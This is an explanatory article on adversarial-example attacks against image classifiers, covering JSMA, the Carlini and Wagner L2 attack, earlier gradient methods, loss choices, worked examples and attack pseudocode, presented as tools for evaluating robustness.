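# The Carlini and Wagner attacks and later targeted attacks as tests of adversarial robustness

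## Adversarial examples and the JSMA attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a change too small for the eye to notice can make a neural network label a photograph of a vehicle "ostrich". Researchers use algorithms called attacks to find such inputs and test how robust a model is, meaning how much an attacker has to change an input before the model misclassifies it.

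An adversarial example proves that a model fails at that distance from the original image, so a successful attack puts an upper bound on the model's robustness. A failed attack proves much less, because a better search might have found an adversarial example. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) demonstrated this with three new attacks that always succeeded against a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from about 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks replaced an older test, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), and later attacks have since replaced them.

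### The classifier and the attacker

An image enters the network as a list $x$ of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image. The network's layers turn these numbers into one score per class. The scores are the logits, $Z(x)$, and a final function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

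The probabilities add up to 1, and the label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest one. With three classes and logits (2, 1, 0), softmax gives roughly (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). Multiplying the logits by ten raises the first probability to 0.99995. A fairly large change in a logit then barely changes the probabilities, so whether an attack works from the logits $Z$ or the probabilities $F$ can matter a lot.

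JSMA and the Carlini and Wagner attacks are white-box attacks, which means the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients, the rates at which the outputs change with each input value. Carlini and Wagner defend this assumption, which is generous to the attacker, as conservative but realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

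An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce one label the attacker chose beforehand. The difference is small on a task with ten distinct classes. It is large on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. A targeted attack can solve the untargeted problem if it is run towards every wrong class and the result closest to the original input is kept, but this takes longer.

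### Four distances

"Slightly" needs a number. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the difference between the altered image and the original. Four distances are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0 \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$$

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

For the change $\delta = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4,\ 0)$, the L0 distance is 2, the L1 distance 0.7, the L2 distance 0.5 and the L∞ distance 0.4.

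The choice of distance determines which of two changes counts as smaller. In a grey image of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.01 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 0.28 and an L∞ distance of 0.01. Turning two black pixels fully white gives distances of 2, 1.41 and 1. The second change is tiny under L0 but the largest possible under L∞. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which distance is best because, they argue, none perfectly measures what people see as similar. For colour images, L0 can count a pixel once if any of its three channels changes, or count each changed channel separately. JSMA counts channels, while Carlini and Wagner think counting pixels makes more sense.

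### The attacks that came before

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the problem in the form that many later attacks inherited. Given an image $x$ and a target label $l$, find the change $r$ with the smallest L2 distance such that the network labels $x + r$ as $l$ and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, so they moved it into the objective and minimised

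$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x + r,\ l)$$

where the loss falls as the network comes to favour $l$, and $c$ sets the price of distance. A search over $c$ then finds the closest image that still gets the target label. The attack takes its name from L-BFGS, the standard optimisation routine that does the minimising. On MNIST, a set of 28×28 grey images of handwritten digits, changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel brought simple networks down to 0% accuracy. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable and still left about half of them correctly labelled. So the attack was finding particular directions, and not just adding a lot of noise. It was also slow, at several seconds per image or more.

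The fast gradient sign method gives up precision for speed, and limits the L∞ distance. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the unhelpful direction moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. The output shift grows with the number of inputs while the largest single change stays at $\epsilon$. The attack therefore computes one gradient of the training loss $J$ and moves every pixel by the same amount:

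$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ for the correct label. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a stronger maxout network misclassified 89.4%. To make the attack targeted, one computes the loss with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

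In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced the single step, which easily overshoots, with many small ones. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, they moved each pixel by 1 per step and clipped the image back to within $\epsilon$ of the original after every step. For $\epsilon = 16$ they took 20 steps. Their targeted version aims for the class with the lowest predicted probability for the image. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the one-step method halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 network even at the smallest $\epsilon$ they tried, but accuracy fell little further until $\epsilon$ passed 32. The least-likely-class version caused the network to misclassify most images at quite small $\epsilon$. Later authors often treat the iterated method and projected gradient descent as the same method, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images,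 Graphs and Text* (2019) does.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) returns to the L2 norm and is untargeted. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary is exactly $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$. Real networks have curved boundaries between many classes, so DeepFool replaces each boundary with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the total change by about 2% to cross the boundary. For a LeNet network on MNIST, the average change was 0.20 of the image's L2 length, against 0.25 for L-BFGS and 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds, and L-BFGS took more than four seconds. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is a little unfair, because that attack was designed for L∞, not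 L2.

None of these methods is designed to keep the number of altered pixels low. L-BFGS and the gradient sign methods typically change almost every pixel.

### How JSMA chooses its pixels

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed JSMA to change as few input values as possible, which makes it an L0 attack. They motivated it with a toy network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. The network's output is 0.11 at the input (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43), but near (1, 0) it barely changes with small changes to either input. An attacker who knows where the function is steep can use that to choose which inputs to change.

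The attack takes this information from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value. The gradient sign methods differentiate the training loss, which combines all the classes into one number. The Jacobian has separate derivatives for each class, so the attacker can see how changing a pixel affects the target class $t$ and how it affects the other classes.

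A useful pixel should raise the target and lower the others. Very few pixels manage both when taken singly, so JSMA scores them in pairs. For pixels $p$ and $q$ it computes

$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z(x)_t}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}}\ \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial Z(x)_j}{\partial x_i}$$

For each pair of pixels, $\alpha$ is the effect that raising both pixels has on the target logit, and $\beta$ is the combined effect on all the other logits. The attack picks the pair with the largest $-\alpha\beta$ among those with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$. These scores make up the saliency map that the attack is named after.

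Papernot and colleagues give an example of how pairing pixels helps. One pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a sum of 0.1 for the other classes, so it narrowly fails the second condition. Another has a target derivative of −0.5 and a sum of −6, so it narrowly fails the first. Together they have $\alpha = 4.5$ and $\beta = -5.9$, so the pair easily meets both conditions.

As an example of the selection, suppose that for three pixels the derivatives of the target logit are (2, 1, −1) and the summed derivatives of the other logits are (−1, −3, −2).

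| Pair | α | β | −αβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 + 1 = 3 | −1 − 3 = −4 | 12 |
| (1, 3) | 2 − 1 = 1 | −1 − 2 = −3 | 3 |
| (2, 3) | 1 − 1 = 0 | −3 − 2 = −5 | excluded, because α is not above 0 |

The attack picks pixels 1 and 2. Pixel 3 would lower the target logit if raised alone, and it remains a candidate only because raising pixel 1 with it can offset the decrease.

JSMA then raises both chosen pixels by 1 and removes them from the list of candidates. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so this always saturates the pixels at full white. The attack recomputes the Jacobian on the altered image and selects another pair. It stops when the network outputs the target class, when no candidates remain, or when it reaches its limit on changed pixels. In the main experiment the limit was 14.5% of the image's 784 pixels, which allows 56 rounds, or 112 pixels. The JSMA paper describes the procedure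 as a best-first search without backtracking, meaning that the attack never reverses a change, even if the choice later looks poor.

A mirror-image version darkens pixels instead, with the signs of both conditions reversed.

### Logits or probabilities

The formulas above and the original experiments use logits. Papernot and colleagues explained that softmax produces extreme derivative values, which makes the map less informative. When the same group later tested a defence, they computed the derivatives from the softmax outputs. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this with them by correspondence, and call the logit version JSMA-Z and the softmax version JSMA-F. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) credits Carlini and Wagner with the switch to softmax, which seems to be a misreading.

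JSMA-F and JSMA-Z can choose quite different pixels. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the target class gains, the other classes lose in total. In JSMA-F, $\beta$ therefore always equals $-\alpha$, the score reduces to $\alpha^2$, and the condition on $\beta$ is redundant. The attack takes the pair of pixels that raises the target's probability fastest. In JSMA-Z the logits can all rise together, so both conditions matter, but a class with no chance of being predicted counts as much in $\beta$ as the target's closest rival. The two versions fail for different reasons on the defence that the group tested next.

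### The MNIST result and its use as a test

In their main experiment, Papernot and colleagues attacked a LeNet network with 99.4% test accuracy on MNIST. They took 10,000 digits from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to turn every digit into each of the nine others, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack reached the target in 97.10% of them. The successful examples differed from their originals in 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Allowing the attack to change more than 14.5% of the pixels hardly increased the success rate. Digits were hard to turn into a 1 or a 7 and easy to turn into a 0, an 8 or a 9. The darkening version of the attack succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

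Thirty-two white pixels on a small black-and-white digit are visible. "The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" reports a study in which 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were asked whether each image was a digit and which one. They named the right digit for 95.3% of unaltered images. The figure was still 90% with up to about 14% of the pixels changed, and it dropped to 71% beyond that. The paper concludes that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but the study shows only that they can still read the digits, because it did not ask whether they noticed the changed pixels.

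An attacker may only need the altered image to remain readable, though, and changing only a few values has a practical advantage. The original paper gives the example of a malware file, in which an attacker can't change every byte slightly but might be able to alter a few. JSMA also attempted the hardest goal, making a model assign any given image to any chosen class, so a defence that stopped it appeared to have stopped a strong attack. Its success rate and the number of pixels it changed were also easy to compare before and after a defence was added. The original paper already used JSMA in this way. After 18,000 adversarial examples were added to the training data, the success rate fell by 7.2% and the average distortion rose by 37.5%.

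JSMA became well known through its use the same year to test defensive distillation. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed this method, in which a network learns from the output probabilities of an earlier network of the same design. Distillation reduced JSMA's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The average minimum number of input values an attacker had to change rose by 790% on MNIST and 556% on CIFAR-10.

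Those figures, though impressive, depend on JSMA's greedy search as well as on the defended networks. JSMA makes only one size of change, never reconsiders a pixel, and stalls when no pair of pixels meets its two conditions, so it can fail on a network that has many adversarial examples close by. A low success rate could come from a robust network or a weak search, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Carlini and Wagner's attacks resolved this question for distillation a year later, and their L0 attack also needed fewer pixels than JSMA on undefended networks.

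*A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) still ranks JSMA among the most widely recognised and used attacks. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) breaks attacks into interchangeable components, one of which is JSMA's saliency map.

### The cost of searching pairs

Scoring one pair takes a few additions and a multiplication, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of input values. A 784-pixel image of a digit has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs, and JSMA goes through nearly all of them in every round. Even so, Papernot and colleagues produced each example in less than a second.

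An ImageNet picture at the size Inception v3 accepts has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, and JSMA searches over pairs of them. Carlini and Wagner put the work at $2^{36}$ operations per step, about 69 billion. This is roughly the square of 268,203, so it counts each pair in both orders. Counting each pair once would halve the work, which helps very little when the attack needs many steps. Carlini and Wagner also tried scoring pixels one at a time, but the success rate fell so sharply that they recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists the computation needed for large images as an important limitation of the attack. Papernot and colleagues had written that they saw no reason why the method should not perform well on larger architectures, which may be true for a larger network that reads the same small images. Variants such as the one in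 *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) aimed to make the search faster and more flexible.

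## The Carlini and Wagner objective and the L2 attack

JSMA chooses which pixels to change two at a time and never reverses a choice. Carlini and Wagner instead use a standard optimiser, which adjusts every pixel slightly at each of thousands of steps. How well this works depends on the quantity being minimised, and much of their paper is about choosing that quantity.

### Turning the constraint into a penalty

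For a target class $t$, the problem is the one that the L-BFGS attack posed for L2, now written for any of the distances:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t \quad \text{and} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The label stays constant except at the boundaries between classes, so it gives an optimiser no gradient to follow. The attack therefore replaces the label condition with a function $f$ that changes gradually and satisfies

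$$f(x+\delta) \le 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad C(x+\delta) = t$$

While the label is still wrong, $f$ is positive and its gradient shows which changes bring the target closer. The attack then moves $f$ out of the conditions and into the objective:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The trade-off constant $c > 0$ sets the weight of $f$ relative to the distance. The L-BFGS attack multiplies the distance by its constant instead, so a large $c$ in that attack has the same effect as a small $c$ here.

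Carlini and Wagner call the two problems equivalent, in the sense that some value of $c$ gives both the same best solution. This equivalence applies to exact solutions, but gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point and may never reach one, so the choice of $f$ and $c$ makes a large difference in practice.

### A two-pixel example

Take an image with only two pixels, $x = (0.3, 0.3)$, and suppose that

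$$f = \max(2 - 3\delta_1 - 4\delta_2,\ 0)$$

The target class's logit starts 2 below the largest other logit. Brightening the first pixel closes this gap by 3 per unit, and brightening the second closes it by 4 per unit. The label changes at the line $3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2 = 2$. The nearest point on that line lies in the direction (3, 4), at a distance of $2/\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 0.4$. The smallest L2 change is therefore $\delta = (0.24, 0.32)$, and the altered image is (0.54, 0.62), where both pixel values are valid.

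Now try to find the same answer with the penalty. The L2 attack uses the squared distance, so the objective is

$$\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + c \cdot \max(2 - 3\delta_1 - 4\delta_2,\ 0)$$

While the target class still has the lower score, setting both derivatives to zero gives $2\delta_1 = 3c$ and $2\delta_2 = 4c$, or $\delta = (1.5c,\ 2c)$. The gap at this $\delta$ is $2 - 12.5c$, which reaches zero at $c = 0.16$.

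| c | Best δ | Length | Remaining gap f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (0.075, 0.10) | 0.125 | 1.375 | fails |
| 0.10 | (0.15, 0.20) | 0.25 | 0.75 | fails |
| 0.16 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.40 | 0 | succeeds |
| 1 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.40 | 0 | succeeds |
| 1,000 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.40 | 0 | succeeds |

Every $c$ below 0.16 fails because the minimum lies short of the boundary, at a point where moving further would increase the distance term more than it would reduce $c \cdot f$. Any $c$ of 0.16 or more gives the optimum, since $f$ is zero past the boundary and further movement only adds distance.

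The switch is more abrupt with plain L2 distance than with its square. Each unit of movement in the best direction then adds 1 to the distance term and reduces the penalty by $5c$, so the best solution jumps from no change to the full change of 0.4 as $c$ rises past 0.2.

### Choosing c

A value of 1,000 does no harm in the example because $f$ has the same gradient everywhere on the near side of the boundary, and this gradient points straight at the boundary's nearest part. Even minimising $f$ alone, with no distance term, would start in the right direction.

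Because real networks have curved boundaries, the direction in which $f$ falls fastest at the original image need not lead to the closest adversarial example. When $c$ is large, the first steps follow that direction and the distance term has almost no effect, which Carlini and Wagner describe as overly greedy behaviour. The image then crosses the boundary farther from the original than necessary. Once across, $f$ is zero and the distance term moves the image back, but only to the part of the boundary it has just crossed. To find a closer part, the optimiser has to move along the boundary, and each time the image crosses back, the large penalty pushes it out again. The optimiser therefore often settles on a poor solution, even though the exact minimum of the objective would be fine.

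In an earlier version of their paper, which poses the problem for untargeted attacks, Carlini and Wagner tried values of $c$ from 0.01 to 1,000,000 with a loss based on the softmax probabilities. The attack rarely succeeded for $c$ below 1, gave stable results between 1 and 100, and found more distant examples above 100. Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest $c$ that succeeds. That choice came within 5% of the distance at the best $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. It's a good rule, though it sometimes misses a noticeably closer example.

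The right value of $c$ differs from image to image, so the attack searches for it. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a library of attacks and defences, also describes the aim as finding the smallest $c$ for which the minimising image brings the loss to zero. Carlini's (2016) code in *l2_attack.py* starts at $c = 0.001$ and multiplies it by 10 after each failure. After the first success, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that succeeded. By default, it tries nine values in total.

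On the two-pixel problem, assuming perfect minimisation each time, the nine values would be 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.156 and 0.184. The first three and 0.156 fail, and the other five return (0.24, 0.32).

### Keeping the pixels valid

The remaining condition is that every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. The L-BFGS attack used an optimiser that handles such limits itself. Carlini and Wagner wanted to be able to use optimisers that do not, especially Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size separately for each variable. In their tests, plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam all produced equally good solutions, but Adam converged almost ten times faster. They compared three ways to enforce the limits with such optimisers.

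Projection takes an ordinary step and then clips any pixel that has left the range. This suits plain gradient descent, but momentum methods and Adam also use information from earlier steps. Clipping changes the image without updating that information, so the next step can be a bad one.

Clipping inside the objective replaces $f(x+\delta)$ with $f(\min(\max(x+\delta, 0), 1))$, so the network evaluates a clipped copy and the variables themselves don't change. This keeps the optimiser's memory consistent, but it can remove the gradient. If an entry of $x+\delta$ rises well above 1, the clipped pixel stays at 1 under small changes to that entry. The derivative of the clipped objective with respect to the entry is then zero, so the gradient gives no direction for lowering the pixel even when doing so would help.

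The third way is a change of variables. The attack optimises a new variable $w_i$ for each pixel value and computes the pixel from it:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1 for any real $w_i$, and no clipping is necessary.

The slope of a pixel with respect to $w_i$ never reaches zero, but it can get small. For a pixel with value $p$, it is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99. An exactly black or white pixel would need an infinite $w_i$, so Carlini's code scales the image's values by 0.9999995 before inverting the function. The slope at a black pixel is still only about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and most of an MNIST image is black. Adam divides each variable's step by the recent size of its gradient, which should mostly make up for the small slopes.

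### Seven candidate losses

Many functions meet the condition on $f$, at least roughly, and Carlini and Wagner compared seven. Write $F_t$ and $Z_t$ for the target's probability and logit at the altered image, and $F_r$ and $Z_r$ for those of its strongest rival. With the misprints corrected, the first candidate is cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, shifted by a constant:

$$f_1 = -\log F_t - 1$$

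Four more candidates work from the softmax probabilities:

$$f_2 = \max(F_r - F_t,\ 0) \qquad f_3 = \log\big(1 + e^{F_r - F_t}\big) - \log 2$$

$$f_4 = \max(0.5 - F_t,\ 0) \qquad f_5 = -\log(2F_t)$$

The last two apply the formulas of $f_2$ and $f_3$ to the logits:

$$f_6 = \max(Z_r - Z_t,\ 0) \qquad f_7 = \log\big(1 + e^{Z_r - Z_t}\big) - \log 2$$

Both $f_2$ and $f_6$ measure how far the target class is behind the highest-scoring other class, and both are zero once the target leads. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* calls $f_6$ a margin loss. The functions $f_3$ and $f_7$ replace the sharp corner at zero with a smooth curve. Both $f_4$ and $f_5$ are stricter than necessary, because they reach zero only when the target has half the total probability, although a target among ten classes could win with 0.3. The function $f_1$ reaches zero at a target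 probability of about 0.37, which neither guarantees that the target wins nor is necessary for it to win. The constant added in $f_1$ determines where this zero falls but doesn't change the gradient, so it has no effect on the direction of the search.

The published formulas need correcting in three places. The printed $f_1$ has the wrong sign, so minimising it would make the target less likely. The printed $f_5$ is $-\log(2F_t - 2)$, which is undefined because $F_t$ is a probability and so $2F_t - 2$ is never positive. The definitions below the formulas also mention a class $s$ that the formulas no longer contain.

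Carlini and Wagner seem to have introduced these errors when they rewrote the formulas for a target class. In the earlier version, $s$ is the correct class, which an untargeted attack tries to make less likely. There $-\text{loss}_{F,s} + 1$ has the right sign, and the fifth candidate, $-\log(2 - 2F_s)$, is well defined. The natural repair of $f_5$ is $-\log(2F_t)$, which differs from the corrected $f_1$ only by a constant. The two are equivalent for optimisation, so it isn't clear from the formulas what Carlini and Wagner ran for $f_5$ in the targeted experiment.

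### What the comparison found

Carlini and Wagner compared the losses in targeted attacks on 1,000 MNIST instances. For each loss, they ran 20 steps of the search for $c$, with 10,000 Adam iterations per step. With the tanh change of variables and an average target class, the logit margin $f_6$ succeeded every time, with a mean L2 distortion of 3.47. Cross-entropy gave a mean of 4.35, about 25% more. These numbers are more useful for ranking the losses than as absolute distances, because the same paper reports a mean of only 1.76 for the finished attack on MNIST.

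The earlier version reports the untargeted comparison, also on 1,000 random instances, for all three ways of keeping pixels valid:

| Loss | Success rate | Mean L2, tanh | Mean L2, clipping inside f | Mean L2, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1, cross-entropy | 100% | 2.03 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| f2, margin on probabilities | 78–79% | 1.34 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| f3, smooth margin on probabilities | 53–54% | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
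| f4, probability threshold | 73–74% | 1.58 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| f5, log of probability | 100% | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| f6, margin on logits | 100% | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| f7, smooth margin on logits | 100% | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.14 |

The choice of loss mattered far more than the treatment of pixel limits. Among the losses that always succeeded, cross-entropy found adversarial examples up to almost twice as far from the original image as the best losses did. For $f_6$, the mean distances under the three pixel treatments differed by at most 0.16, while the standard deviation between images was about 0.4. If the means for $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ cover only successful attacks, they leave out the harder images and may make these losses look better than they are.

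Both $f_1$ and $f_5$ take the logarithm of a probability, but $f_5$ did as well as the logit margin while $f_1$ did badly, because the two losses differ in how steep they are at the start of the search.

### Why one c cannot suit every loss

Suppose only two classes matter, the correct class $s$ and the target $t$, and let $m = Z_t - Z_s$ be the target's lead. It starts negative. The softmax formula then gives $F_t = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ and $F_s = 1 - F_t$. The untargeted forms of the losses have these slopes as the lead grows:

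$$\frac{d}{dm}\log F_s = -F_t \qquad \frac{d}{dm}\big(-\log(1-F_s)\big) = -F_s \qquad \frac{d}{dm}\max(-m,\ 0) = -1 \ \text{ for } m < 0$$

The first belongs to $f_1$, the second to $f_5$ and the third to $f_6$. On a confidently classified image, $F_t$ is nearly zero, so $f_1$ is almost flat where the search begins. Both $f_5$ and $f_6$ have a slope close to −1 there.

Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. In the two-class formula for $f_1$, a gradient of $2^{-20}$ corresponds to a target logit almost 14 below that of the correct class, and $2^{-1}$ corresponds to equal logits. The match can only be rough, because the gradient with respect to the image also depends on how quickly the logits change with the pixels.

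No value of $c$ works well when the gradient grows by a factor of $2^{19}$, about half a million. With plain L2 distance, moving the image by a small amount adds the same amount to the objective, so the move lowers the objective only if $c$ times the gradient is greater than 1. Near the original image this requires $c > 2^{20}$, about a million, while at the adversarial example 2 would be enough. If $c$ is 2, the search never leaves the original image. If $c$ is a million, it does, but by the time it reaches the boundary the penalty outweighs the distance by a factor of about 500,000, and the search becomes greedy in the way described above. A value in between is too small at the start and too large at the end.

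Squaring the distance doesn't solve the problem. The squared distance is flat at $\delta = 0$, so even a small $c$ lets the image change, but the change stops growing when $2\|\delta\|_2$ equals $c$ times the size of the gradient. For $c = 2$ and a gradient of size $2^{-20}$, $\|\delta\|_2$ is then about one millionth.

The logit margin avoids these problems because its slope stays roughly the same along the whole path. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) recommends logit-based losses because logits mostly vary linearly, while the value of a loss can vary exponentially.

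Cross-entropy has a second fault. After the label has changed, $\log F_s$ keeps falling without limit, so the optimiser can lower the objective by moving ever further from the original. It ends up with examples that the network misclassifies very confidently but that are far from the original. The logit margin avoids this because it is zero as soon as the target class has the largest logit, which leaves only the distance to minimise.

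This second fault probably explains more of the targeted result. An attacker who wants class $t$ would normally minimise $-\log F_t$, whose slope is $-(1-F_t)$. That slope is close to −1 at the start, so the argument about tiny initial gradients doesn't apply. But the slope is still −0.5 when the target ties for the highest probability, so minimising the loss keeps raising the target's confidence beyond what the attacker needs.

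A tiny gradient can also round to exactly zero in a computer's limited precision, and then no value of $c$ helps. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation* reports an example from two small CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and one without. The L2 attack with its usual loss on the logits succeeded on 100% of the images for both networks. With losses computed from softmax outputs or cross-entropy, the attack failed on some images, and those images had a cross-entropy loss of zero. Someone who saw only these failures might have concluded that the images were robust.

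### The L2 attack step by step

The finished attack combines the squared L2 distance, the tanh variable and a logit margin. It searches for the $w$ that minimises

$$\big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\big)$$

$$\text{where} \quad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The confidence $\kappa \ge 0$ is the minimum margin by which the target's logit must exceed every other logit. The search in the following pseudocode uses the default settings from Carlini's code file. The restarts, rounding and repair come from the paper and are not in that file.

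```
input: image x, target t, confidence κ, logits Z

lower = 0;  upper = none;  c = 0.001;  best = none

repeat 9 times:
    success = false
    for each starting point (x, then random points near x):
        choose w so that (tanh(w) + 1) / 2 = starting point
        reset Adam
        repeat 10,000 times:
            x'   = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
            lead = Z(x')[t] − largest other logit of x'
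            if lead ≥ κ and the label is t:
                success = true
                if x' is closer to x than best:  best = x'
            loss = ‖x' − x‖² + c · max(−lead, −κ)
            take one Adam step on w to reduce loss
    if success:  upper = c
    else:        lower = c
    if upper exists:  c = (lower + upper) / 2
    else:             c = 10 · c

if best = none:  return failure
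round every value of best to the nearest multiple of 1/255
while the label of best is not t:
    change one pixel value to bring back the target label
return best
```

The attack keeps the closest successful image from any iteration at any value of $c$, so a bad final step doesn't worsen the result. Carlini's code restarts from the original image and resets Adam's state for each new $c$. It also writes the penalty as $\max(0, \kappa - \text{lead})$. This equals the formula above plus the constant $\kappa$, so the minimum is in the same place.

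Random starting points help the attack avoid getting stuck in local minima, where every small step makes the objective worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner sample these points from a ball around the original image, whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. Using several starting points reduced the average distortion by 12%. This is a modest gain for several times the computation, but it shows that a single run often misses the closest example.

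An untargeted version changes only the penalty, which becomes the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. The attack can then end in whichever wrong class is easiest to reach.

The attack requires the logits, but software often returns only the probabilities. Carlini (2016) therefore asks users of *nn robust attacks*, the official code for the three attacks, to supply the network without its softmax layer.

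### Confidence

With $\kappa = 0$, the attack stops as soon as the target class's logit equals the largest logit among the other classes, which gives the smallest distance. Carlini and Wagner use this setting for their distance measurements. The resulting image lies right next to the decision boundary, and the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that any slight further change may undo the misclassification.

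A larger $\kappa$ moves the image further into the target class, but also further from the original image. If the two-pixel attack requires a lead of 1, the condition becomes $3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2 = 3$. The best change is then (0.36, 0.48). Its length increases from 0.4 to 0.6, and the smallest $c$ that works increases from 0.16 to 0.24.

A logit lead of $\kappa$ makes the target at least $e^\kappa$ times as probable as any other class, or about 148 times for $\kappa = 5$. Networks differ in the scale of their logits, so a lead that is large for one may be small for another. In *Feature Squeezing*, a paper on detecting adversarial examples, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) needed confident ones because their networks assigned ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 images average top probabilities of 99% and 92%. A detector could have rejected a barely misclassified image just for its low confidence. Attackers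 also raise $\kappa$ when they want an adversarial example made on one model to work on another.

### Rounding to 256 levels

The optimiser treats pixel values as real numbers, but an ordinary image file stores each one as a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem and then round each pixel to the nearest value the file can store.

Earlier work mostly ignored this rounding step. The fast gradient sign method with $\epsilon = 0.1$ moves each value by about 25 levels, so a rounding error of up to half a level rarely matters. The L2 attack makes much smaller changes. Its mean distortion for an average target on CIFAR-10 was 0.33. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, that is about 0.006 per value, or one and a half levels.

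In the two-pixel example, the optimum (0.54, 0.62) corresponds to levels 137.7 and 158.1. Rounding gives 138 and 158, and the target keeps a lead of about 0.002. Rounding the first pixel down to 137 instead would put the target behind by about 0.010. An attack that stops exactly at the boundary can therefore fail once its pixels are rounded.

If rounding undoes the attack, Carlini and Wagner repair the image with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time among the permitted levels. Their success rates count only images that have gone through this processing. Xu and colleagues also rounded images to 8 bits per channel before scoring them. They ran the original authors' code on 100 images from each dataset, once with the next class in the list as the target and once with the least likely class:

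| Dataset | Target | Success rate | Mean L2 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | next class | 99% | 2.87 | 0.3 |
| MNIST | least likely | 100% | 3.22 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | next class | 100% | 0.29 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | least likely | 100% | 0.36 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet | next class | 90% | 0.67 | 20.6 |
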